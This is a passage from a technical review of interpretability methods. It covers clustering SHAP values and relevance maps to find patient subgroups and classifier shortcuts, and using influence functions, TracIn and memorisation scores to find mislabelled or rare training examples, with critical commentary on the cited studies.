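The dots stand for small random contributions from the other eight features. A high $f_1$ makes class 1 likely, a high $f_2$ makes class 2 likely, and if both are very negative, the case almost certainly belongs to class 3. Class 1 therefore consists mostly of cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, and class 2 mostly of cases where both are negative. Class 3 has two kinds of cases, those with a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$ and those with the reverse.

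An XGBoost model classified 90% of the test cases correctly. UMAP and HDBSCAN then found four clusters in the SHAP values: one for class 1, one for class 2, and one for each of the two kinds of class 3 members.

Since we know the rule, we can check whether it treats the two subgroups differently. Take one case from each, set the other eight features to zero, and raise $x_1$ by 1:

| | $x_1 = 3,\ x_2 = -3$ | $x_1 = -3,\ x_2 = 3$ |
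|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ before | −36 and −36 | −36 and −36 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ after | −44 and −52 | −20 and −28 |

Both cases start with the same scores, but the change moves the first deeper into class 3 and the second towards the other two classes. A model that has learned the rule well will also show this differential treatment. Clustering revealed it without any labels for the subgroups.

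Lin and Fukuyama found no clusters in the raw features because they had spread the cases evenly. The four groups exist only in the rule that assigns the classes, so the comparison with the raw data is less informative than it looks.

The number of clusters also depended on the settings. With a finer setting, HDBSCAN split the class 1 cluster in two based on a feature that had only a small effect on the class. Lin and Fukuyama take this as a sign of stability, because the method picked up a minor difference without obscuring the four main clusters. But an analyst who didn't know the true rule would have had to decide whether the data contained four subgroups or five.

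### Clinical studies

In most medical uses, the true groups are unknown. Cooper, Doyle and Bourke (2021), in *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, applied the method to COVID-19 symptoms and had no established list of symptom groups to check their clusters against. They were responding to a common complaint that the results of ordinary cluster analysis are hard to interpret or act on. They used XGBoost, SHAP values, UMAP and HDBSCAN, in that order, as Lin and Fukuyama later did.

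Wong, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases Using UK Biobank*, looked for subgroups among people who became seriously ill. They predicted severe and fatal infections from 97 measurements taken years before the pandemic, then clustered the SHAP values with a version of k-means that also discards unhelpful features. They found two clusters among 2,386 severe cases and three among 477 deaths. One cluster of deaths contained younger people whose waist size raised their predicted risk. Another contained older people who took more medications and had more signs of diabetes, and the third fell in between.

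Wong and colleagues suggest that these may be biologically distinct kinds of fatal infection. A simpler explanation is that the clusters mostly reflect age. In their model of deaths, age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.708, ten times that of the next feature, so any method that groups people by their SHAP values will tend to separate the old from the young. The clusters would then have different inputs but follow the same rule. The model may also respond differently to a large waist in younger people, since it had an interaction between waist size and age, but this evidence comes from the interaction values and not from the clusters. The significance tests between clusters add little evidence for distinct kinds of infection, because the algorithm had chosen the clusters to differ on the same values.

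*Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (Zheng, Allam and colleagues, 2026), which studies delirium after surgery, is an example of current practice. It begins with 3,000 simulated patients, each with 30 features and one of three hidden types of disease. The types were defined by thresholds; one type, for instance, required feature 12 and at least one of features 10 and 11 to be above 0.5. Clustering the SHAP values recovered all the types almost perfectly, while clustering the raw features failed. But the features were independent of each other, so here too the raw data had no clusters by design.

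Zheng and colleagues then studied 3,118 real intensive-care patients aged 65 or over, with 587 features each. No one knew the true types of delirium. The researchers chose four clusters using numerical criteria and physicians' advice. Three represented possible types of delirium. In one, a low count of eosinophils (a kind of white blood cell) raised the predicted risk. In another, breathing rate and blood pressure mattered more. In the third, almost every patient had dementia.

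They consider the dementia cluster strong support for their approach, since doctors have long known that dementia makes delirium more likely. The cluster does show that the model learned a real association, but a doctor could have found this group by sorting the records on a single column, so it is weak evidence that the other two clusters are real. The model was also only moderately accurate. Given one patient who developed delirium and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly about 74% of the time, and the SHAP values explain its predictions whether they are right or wrong.

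Zheng and colleagues cite Arslan and colleagues as evidence that SHAP values separate outcome classes better than raw features do. The cancer data from Schulz and colleagues would have been a much better citation, because the results from Arslan and colleagues were so close to zero.

### Do different models give the same clusters?

If the subgroups exist among the patients and aren't an artifact of one model, clustering the SHAP values from other accurate models should reveal them too. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, tested this with a single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network. On the simulated data, the models were 89%, 94% and 96% accurate, respectively, and their SHAP values formed the same four main clusters. The decision tree's SHAP values also formed scattered tiny clusters, because all cases that end in the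 same leaf get similar values. Lin and Fukuyama judged the agreement by eye, after colouring the three maps according to one model's clusters. They don't report a numerical measure, but visual comparison is probably good enough for groups this clear.

In the Alzheimer's data, where the true subgroups are unknown, the three models' SHAP values grouped people very differently, although the models were again about equally accurate (91% to 93%). XGBoost split each diagnosis into several clusters. The neural network put the cognitively normal people in one cluster and everyone else on a continuous path from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease. When Lin and Fukuyama coloured this path by the XGBoost clusters, members of the same cluster still lay near each other, but no gaps separated the clusters.

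This suggests that the models roughly agree on which patients are similar but disagree on whether they form separate groups. The gaps may come from XGBoost, whose output changes in jumps because it is built from trees, or from UMAP, which Lin and Fukuyama warn can break data into too many clusters. Some of the difference may also come from using different sets of patients, since the neural network couldn't handle missing values and was used only on the 737 patients with complete records.

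The clusters also changed between the two papers, although both used XGBoost on the same 2,422 people:

| Diagnosis | Clusters in the 2025 paper | Clusters in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 2 | 3 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 2 | 3 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3 | 2 |

One contrast did appear in both papers. The model diagnosed some Alzheimer's patients mainly from the Clinical Dementia Rating, which relies on interviews with the patient and a carer, while for others the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and attention, mattered more. In the 2025 paper, two clusters had almost the same average prediction, but the rating contributed 1.91 towards Alzheimer's disease in one and 0.57 in the other, while the examination contributed 0.22 and 1.21. The 2026 paper has the same pattern with smaller differences, 0.97 against 0.58 for the rating and 0.31 against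 0.84 for the examination.

Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups might benefit from different treatments, aimed at the abilities that each test measures. That is a big leap, because the tests overlap. Both measure how impaired a person is, so the model could rely on either one for a patient who does badly on both. To justify separate treatments, one would first have to show that the patients differ in their actual abilities, and then that they respond differently to treatment.

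The method also assumes that a column means the same thing in every row. Lin and Fukuyama's third dataset, of handwritten digits, breaks this assumption because its columns are pixels, and the same stroke falls on different pixels in different images. A convolutional neural network, which detects shapes wherever they appear in an image, classified 98% of the digits correctly, compared with 96% for XGBoost. But its SHAP values formed clear clusters only for 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the other six digits ran together. Two images of a 3 can have quite different SHAP values even if the network classifies both by the same curve.

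## How does clustering relevance maps expose shortcuts in image models?

Relevance maps, like the SHAP values of the handwritten digits, are tied to pixel positions. Clustering them therefore works best when a cue appears in roughly the same place in many images, as the source tag did in the horse photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag clusters with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which they designed to detect shortcuts. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the available data but have no valid link to the task. Researchers also call them Clever Hans features, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

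### How SpRAy works

The analyst uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a relevance map for each image in one class, then shrinks the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a 20 × 20 grid and summed the relevance within each cell. Shrinking the maps makes the clustering faster and more robust. They got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

The next step is to link each map to the maps most like it. For $n$ images, each map gets links to its $k = \log n$ nearest neighbours, which is about 6 for a class of 400 images. The similarity of maps $i$ and $j$ is

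$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if either map is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of the other} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These numbers form a matrix $W$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$ count the links of each map. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

Its eigenvalues indicate how many groups the graph contains. To see why, give each image a number $v_i$. Then

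$$v^\top L v = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

which is zero only if linked images always have the same number. If the graph falls into separate pieces, we can choose a different number for each piece, so $L$ has one zero eigenvalue per piece.

Take four images, with links only between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins images 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one of them is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. This jump is called the eigengap. (In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.)

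To assign images to groups, the analyst uses each image's entries in the first few eigenvectors as its coordinates and clusters them with an ordinary algorithm such as k-means. Someone then looks at the images and relevance maps in each group and works out what they share. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", which slightly overstates the automation, because SpRAy only produces the groups and a person has to notice that the images in one of them all have a tag.

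### The horse photographs

The horses come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image and fits a linear model to the summary. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80% and the neural network 82%, so comparing their scores wouldn't show that they relied on different things.

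SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps:

- photographs it recognised by the horse and rider
- photographs in portrait format that it recognised by the source tag
- photographs it recognised by wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- photographs in landscape format that it recognised by the source tag

The neural network's maps formed a single connected cloud. The raw images did too, grouping loosely by colour and composition, so clustering the images would have missed the tag.

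One tag produced two clusters, probably because it lands on different cells of the grid when tall and wide photographs are shrunk to the same square. The classifier uses the same cue in both clusters, so the split is likely an artefact of the method. An analyst who treated each cluster as a separate strategy would have counted one too many.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed.

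The Fisher vector classifier also labeled a photograph of a car "horse" when the researchers pasted the tag onto it. The cluster therefore marks images that contain the tag, not a subgroup of horse photographs to which the classifier applies a separate rule.

The evidence that the classifiers use hurdles is less clear. Both recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier had relevance on the hurdles themselves. The neural network's relevance was on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse head-on in mid-jump, and the network may simply recognise horses more easily from that view. Editing the hurdles out of the photographs would be a more direct test, as editing was for the tag.

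The researchers ranked all 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue to decide which to inspect. This eigenvalue is close to zero when a class splits into well-separated groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses ranked first and boats second. The classifier relied on the water below boats to identify them, and the boats themselves counted as evidence against the class. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Clustering can't isolate a shortcut that appears in every image of a class. Almost every boat photograph contains water, which is probably why the boat clusters were only weakly separated from the rest.

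### The aeroplane borders

People inspecting relevance maps by hand had already found the horse tag, so it served as a test with a known answer. The neural network's shortcut for aeroplanes was a new discovery. The network's relevance maps for that class had several large gaps between their smallest eigenvalues, and in one small cluster the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders of the image.

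The researchers had added those borders because the network accepts only square images. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by copying the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in the sky, this makes smooth blue strips. They had inspected relevance maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network was using the strips.

To check, they measured how the aeroplane score changed when they made the images square in other ways: mirroring the photograph at its edges, cropping it, or filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. On photographs without aeroplanes, smooth strips of a suitable colour raised the score, so this is again a cue that the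 network uses in every class. It was probably only a supporting cue, since most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes was on the aeroplanes themselves.

### Scoring a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy to datasets of this size.

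They first tried a simpler approach, looking for outliers in a network's internal activations. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the modified dataset. An existing outlier detector was barely better than chance at finding the images with the patch. The same detector worked perfectly on a second dataset, in which they had added the patch to images of all kinds and labelled them all as aeroplanes. A frog labelled as an aeroplane is an outlier in that class, but an aeroplane with a patch still has activations similar to those of other aeroplanes. Shortcuts usually appear alongside valid features, so images containing them needn't be outliers.

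To rank the classes, Anders and colleagues used Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. If $x_i$ is image $i$'s position in the coordinates from the eigenvectors, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ the mean of all images, the two quantities are

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top$$

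For example, splitting the one-dimensional points 0, 1, 10 and 11 down the middle gives a scatter of 50 between the clusters and 1 within them. Splitting 0, 1, 2 and 3 the same way gives 2 and 1, so the first pair of clusters is far more separable. The separability score of a class, $\tau$, is the average separability over a range of clusterings of that class.

Anders and colleagues checked the score by looking for suspected shortcuts in the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a suspected shortcut. In the other two sets, the ranking was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspected shortcuts. The researchers decided what counted as suspicious, so this check measures how well the score matches their judgement, not whether the model relies on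 those features.

The candidates they found include:

- **Laptop:** a large group of nearly identical pictures, all showing the same computer-generated laptop from the same angle with different patterns on its lid. This class had a strikingly high score.
- **Garbage truck:** a watermark in the bottom left corner.
- **Carton:** Chinese characters across the centre, and a second watermark in the bottom right corner that also occurs in other classes.
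- **Mountain bike:** a grey border with a watermark.
- **Stole:** the heads of mannequins wearing the garment.

A person still has to inspect the clusters, because the highest-ranked one may not be a shortcut. Anders and colleagues divided the swimming trunks class into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each contributed to the score. The top cluster contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the suspected shortcut, bare male torsos, ranked third. The torsos separated best in a middle layer of the network rather than in the pixels, probably because a torso has no fixed position or outline.

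A distinct cluster with high relevance on a watermark might seem to settle the matter, but it doesn't show how much the watermark affects the model. Anders and colleagues tested this by pasting suspected shortcuts onto all the validation images. The jigsaw pattern from the jigsaw puzzle class made accuracy collapse. The garbage truck watermark, whose cluster was well separated, hardly changed it, which they found somewhat surprising. (A visible mark can attract relevance without having much effect on the prediction.)

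They also tested handwritten digits with a known shortcut. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured a fifth of that digit's images, left all other images white and trained a separate network. They then coloured every validation image to see whether the network would mistake other digits for the coloured one. The separability score was high for six of the ten networks, and five of those six had below 30% accuracy on the coloured images. The sixth, trained with coloured 1s, mistook other digits for a 1 much less often than its high score would suggest. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its score was close to zero. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but the network may still rely on a shortcut when the score is low.

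### From clusters to group labels

Once an analyst has found a shortcut, the clusters can help remove it. Many correction methods need a group label for every image, which records its class and whether it contains the shortcut. For a classifier that recognises blond hair partly by gender, the four groups are blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Few datasets come with such labels.

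*ExMap* (2024) instead clusters shrunken relevance maps and treats each cluster as a group. It then draws the same number of images from every cluster and retrains only the network's last layer on this balanced set, a correction called deep feature reweighting. The clusters needn't match the true groups exactly. On one dataset with four groups, the method made six clusters, which still separated the common groups from the rare ones.

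The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The table compares ordinary training with two versions of the correction, one that takes its groups from relevance maps and an earlier method, GEORGE, that takes them from the network's internal features.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Groups from internal features | Groups from relevance maps |
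|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high digits | Colour | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| City or country cars | Background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| City or country cars | Object nearby | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Land or water birds | Background | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but GEORGE achieves nearly all of them, and relevance maps add only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. The researchers argue that relevance maps are better because they leave out features that don't affect the prediction. The results are consistent with this, but most of the benefit seems to come from retraining on balanced groups, however one finds them. The correction also lowers average accuracy on some tasks. For blond hair, it fell from 95.9% to 91.8%, as one would expect when a model stops using a shortcut that usually works. The corrected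 models still made mistakes on photographs where the bird appeared with people or other birds.

### When the minority group has eight images

These datasets are fairly favorable to the method. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images for the blond hair task, but there are still 1,387 of them. In medicine, a rare group might contain only a handful of cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy and several correction methods under such conditions.

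They used five datasets. One was synthetic and showed small squares on a plain background, where the task was to judge the square's brightness and the shortcut was the background's brightness. Two used photographs of celebrities. In one, the task was to recognise a smile and the shortcut was a bolder watermark; in the other, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. The fourth contained images of tissue samples with and without breast cancer from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. The fifth contained images of ovarian follicles, where the task was to judge maturity and the shortcut was size.

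Delzer and Bender cut every dataset except the follicles to 800 training and 200 validation images and made two versions of each. In one version, each class had a rare group with 1% of the images, 8 for training and 2 for validation. In the other, only one class had a rare group. They left the follicle dataset unchanged, with 1,507 images and 7.8% of them in the smallest group.

The networks learned the shortcuts thoroughly. When two groups were rare, the network for tissue samples classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but those images contained the same shortcut. On a test set with groups of equal size, it classified 55.3% of images correctly overall and 9.2% in its worst group.

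The next table gives accuracy on the test images, averaged over the four groups, after correction with the true group labels. Deep feature reweighting is the same correction as above. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD needs no group labels. It alters images until the model's prediction changes, asks an expert whether the true class has changed too, and adds the images whose class hasn't changed to the training data. A second network, trained on balanced data, served as the expert. The last column shows whether SpRAy produced group labels that Delzer and Bender considered good enough to use.

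| Dataset | Rare groups | No correction | Deep feature reweighting | RR-ClArC | CFKD | Usable SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% | Yes |
| Squares | 1 | 68.1% | 73.9% | 92.4% | 91.5% | Yes |
| Smiles | 2 | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% | No |
| Smiles | 1 | 59.4% | 58.2% | 80.5% | 86.6% | Yes |
| Blond hair | 2 | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% | No |
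| Blond hair | 1 | 76.2% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 87.2% | No |
| Tissue samples | 2 | 55.3% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% | No |
| Tissue samples | 1 | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Follicles | As found | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | Yes |

SpRAy failed on four of the nine versions. On the other five, correction with SpRAy's labels generally gave lower accuracy than correction with the true labels, because some of SpRAy's labels were wrong. This comparison overstates how well SpRAy works, since it leaves out the four versions where it failed.

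Delzer and Bender also knew which shortcuts they were looking for. They tried different network layers, clustering algorithms, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of shrinking the maps, and they labelled some clusters by hand. For some datasets, they found acceptable clusters only after an extensive search. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters, which is a serious problem for a method meant to discover unknown shortcuts.

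SpRAy succeeded only on the squares when there were two rare groups, and when there was one, it failed only on blond hair, where the shortcut is the most complex. Delzer and Bender point out that gender isn't a single visual feature. A network can infer it from a beard, make-up, hairstyle or the shape of the chin or eyebrows, and different photographs offer different combinations, so the relevance maps don't share a pattern like a tag in a corner. Hairstyle and hair colour also occupy the same pixels, so when a map shows high relevance on the hair, a reader can't tell which of the two the network used.

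Small subgroups are hard to separate in the similarity graph. With 400 training images in a class, the 2019 setting links each map to its 6 nearest neighbours. Eight minority images will form a separate group only if nearly all of them are closer to 6 of the other 7 than to any of the 392 majority images. A few minority maps that happen to resemble majority ones are enough to connect the groups. The horse tag was much easier to find, since a fifth of the photographs had it.

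The eight images may not even have similar maps. Before correction, the network trained on the squares with two rare groups correctly classified every minority training image but only 1.8% of its worst test group. It must have memorised those training images instead of learning a rule that covers them, and if it memorised a different detail in each, their relevance maps would have little in common.

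Better clustering alone wouldn't solve this problem. In Delzer and Bender's experiments on blond hair, even with the true group labels, deep feature reweighting changed worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8% with two rare groups and from 40.6% to 41.8% with one. In the *ExMap* experiments, the same correction on the same task raised it from 41.1% to 84.4%, even though the group labels came from clusters. *ExMap* started from a network already trained on ImageNet, whereas Delzer and Bender trained theirs from scratch. They also retrained on only eight images per group, all of which the network had already seen, and they acknowledge that this probably made the correction less effective.

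## How does the influence of training examples single out outliers?

The networks in Delzer and Bender's experiments had probably memorised their eight minority images individually, and such memorisation is hard to see in relevance maps. Influence estimates how much each training example changed the model, so it is a more direct way to look for such images. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a classic formula for influence from robust statistics to modern machine learning.

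### Reweighting one example

Training chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $R(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Suppose we give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. The parameters shift by some amount $\Delta$, and since the gradient is zero at a minimum,

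$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

For a small shift, $\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta)$ is roughly $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. Writing $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$, and ignoring products of $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$, we get

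$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_z$$

Deleting the example means giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, which moves the parameters by about $\frac1n H^{-1} g_z$. To find the effect on a test case, we multiply by the gradient of the loss on that case. The test loss rises by about $\frac1n I(z, z_{\text{test}})$, where

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

A positive score means that the example helped with the test case. (Koh and Liang define the score with the opposite sign.)

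The example's own gradient $g_z$ is large when the model fits that example badly. In logistic regression, its length is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. An example with $p = 0.05$ therefore has a gradient 95 times as long as one with the same features and $p = 0.99$. Mislabelled examples tend to score high for this reason.

The inverse Hessian raises the scores of unusual examples, even if their labels are right. In a linear regression with a separate coefficient for each group of patients, the Hessian's entry for a group is the group's share of the data. The inverse is therefore 2 for a group that makes up half the data and 5,000 for a group of 4 patients among 20,000. Each of those 4 patients has a large effect on the group's coefficient because only three others help determine it. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable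 machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in neural networks. The gradients of typical examples lie along directions of high curvature, while those of outliers can lie along nearly flat directions, where dividing by the small curvature makes the gradients very large.

The test gradient determines which predictions a training example affects. A patient who changes only the coefficient for children has no influence on predictions for adults.

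Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a logistic regression that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The dataset had 24 children under 10, of whom 3 had returned. They removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. They examined the prediction for one of these test children and found that, among 20,000 patients, the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The coefficients alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

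This is a clear success, and anyone can describe the group without mentioning influence. But Koh and Liang had created the problem themselves and knew to start from a misclassified child. An analyst who started from an adult would probably not have found the four children.

### A regression with one outlier

The calculation fits in a small table for a model with one parameter. An example is a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, fitted to four points with the loss $\frac12(y - \theta x)^2$. Three points lie on $y = 2x$, and the fourth is an outlier at $x = 4$ with $y = 0.5$. The best slope is 1, and the Hessian is the mean of $x^2$, which is 7.5.

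| Point | Residual | Gradient | Estimated change in slope if deleted | Actual change | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.1 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | −0.13 | −0.15 | 2.1 |
| (3, 6) | 3 | −9 | −0.30 | −0.43 | 10.8 |
| (4, 0.5) | −3.5 | 14 | +0.47 | +1.00 | 26.1 |

The outlier's residual is only slightly larger than that of (3, 6), but its self-influence is more than twice as high. Self-influence is $I(z,z) = g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$, which here equals the squared residual times $x^2$, divided by 7.5. A point has high self-influence if it is far from the line and its $x$ is far from zero.

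The table also has two warnings in it. The point (3, 6) has the second-highest self-influence, although there is nothing wrong with it. If we delete the outlier, the line fits the other three points perfectly and their self-influence falls to zero. So the runner-up in a ranking may only be there because of the example above it. (Outliers can also hide each other, since deleting one of two copies changes little.)

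The formula also understates the outlier's effect by more than half, because it assumes that the curvature stays the same after the deletion, and the outlier supplied 16/30 of it. This error hardly matters for an ordinary example in a large dataset, but it might for one of four children, because each supplies a sizeable share of the model's information about children.

### Finding wrong labels

Self-influence is convenient for checking training data because an analyst can compute it without choosing a test case. Koh and Liang tried this on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 training emails, trained a logistic regression, and simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects the flipped labels. This repaired the dataset faster than checking emails at random or in order of training loss. The improvement over training loss suggests that the inverse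 Hessian adds something useful.

The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid it with a method called TracIn, which adds up effects during training instead of imagining a deletion afterwards. When training takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the parameters move by $-\eta g_z$, so the loss on a test case falls by about $\eta\, g_z \cdot g_{\text{test}}$. The practical version sums this over $k$ saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

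$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i)$$

Self-influence is then the sum over checkpoints of the squared gradient length, weighted by step size. Because the formula doesn't divide by the curvature, a rare example scores high only if its gradient is long at some checkpoint. The theory behind the formula assumes training on one example at a time, an assumption Hammoudeh and Lowd call unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

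TracIn nevertheless worked well in the main test. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, choosing for each image the wrong class that an earlier model had scored highest. The top 20% of images by TracIn self-influence contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The figure was below 50% for both Koh and Liang's influence function and representer points, a third method. Someone checking TracIn's top 10,000 images would have found over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, but would also have looked at nearly 6,000 correctly labelled images.

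The difference probably comes from the checkpoints. By the end of training, the network reproduced 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, so its gradients on them had become small. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, from before the network had learned the wrong labels.

The subgroups that stand out can depend on which checkpoint is used. At the 30th checkpoint, the top of the ranking contained many mislabelled deer and frogs, while the ranking at the 150th gave more weight to trucks. Garima and colleagues think this is because the network learns different classes at different times. An analyst with only the 30th checkpoint might conclude that frogs have unusually bad labels, when the pattern comes from the stage of training.

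High self-influence doesn't always mean that an example is rare. In a TracIn analysis of Californian house prices, houses in densely populated areas had the highest scores. One possible reason is that neighbouring houses there can sell for very different prices, so the model fits many of them badly at some point in training.

### Memorised examples and rare subpopulations

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured self-influence by retraining networks. They define memorisation as the probability that a network classifies a training example correctly when the example is in its training data, minus the same probability when it isn't. This is self-influence on accuracy instead of loss. An image of a bee that any network would classify correctly scores near 0, while a truck labelled as a bee scores near 1, because a network would give it that label only after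 training on it.

Deleting each of 50,000 images in turn and retraining often enough to average out the randomness would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. With 4,000 networks, every image is in the training data of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks serve for all the images. The estimate for image $i$ is

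$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in S_k] - \Pr[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin S_k]$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th network and $S_k$ its training subset. Replacing $(x_i, y_i)$ with a test image gives the influence of image $i$ on that test image. By their error bound, the typical error is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks. They used that many for CIFAR-100 and for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

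They wanted to test a theory of why networks memorise training examples. It holds that natural data consist of many subpopulations, most of them rare. If a rare subpopulation has just one member in the training data, training can't distinguish a useful example from a mistake. Memorising a useful example improves accuracy on similar cases, so a network can reach high accuracy only by memorising the mistakes as well.

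The theory predicts that many test images depend on a single memorised training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
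|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. These training images therefore helped the model classify the test images they were paired with, and almost no others.

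Removing memorised examples as a whole hurts accuracy only somewhat more than removing random ones. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images.

This is good evidence that deleting every high-scoring example as an outlier would do real damage. The highest-scoring examples are a mixture of wrong labels, ambiguous pictures and rare but genuine cases, which can't be told apart by score. Feldman and Zhang add that limiting memorisation would hurt under-represented subpopulations the most. This seems likely, although they didn't measure it on any named group.

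The evidence for distinct subpopulations is weaker. Most of the affected test images depend on one training image, so the method mostly finds pairs of similar images rather than larger groups. Such pairs would appear if the data contained thousands of small, separate groups, as the theory assumes, but also if it became sparser away from the typical images without clear boundaries. Some of the pairs are also artefacts of how people collected the data. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together, though these make up less than a fifth of the pairs.

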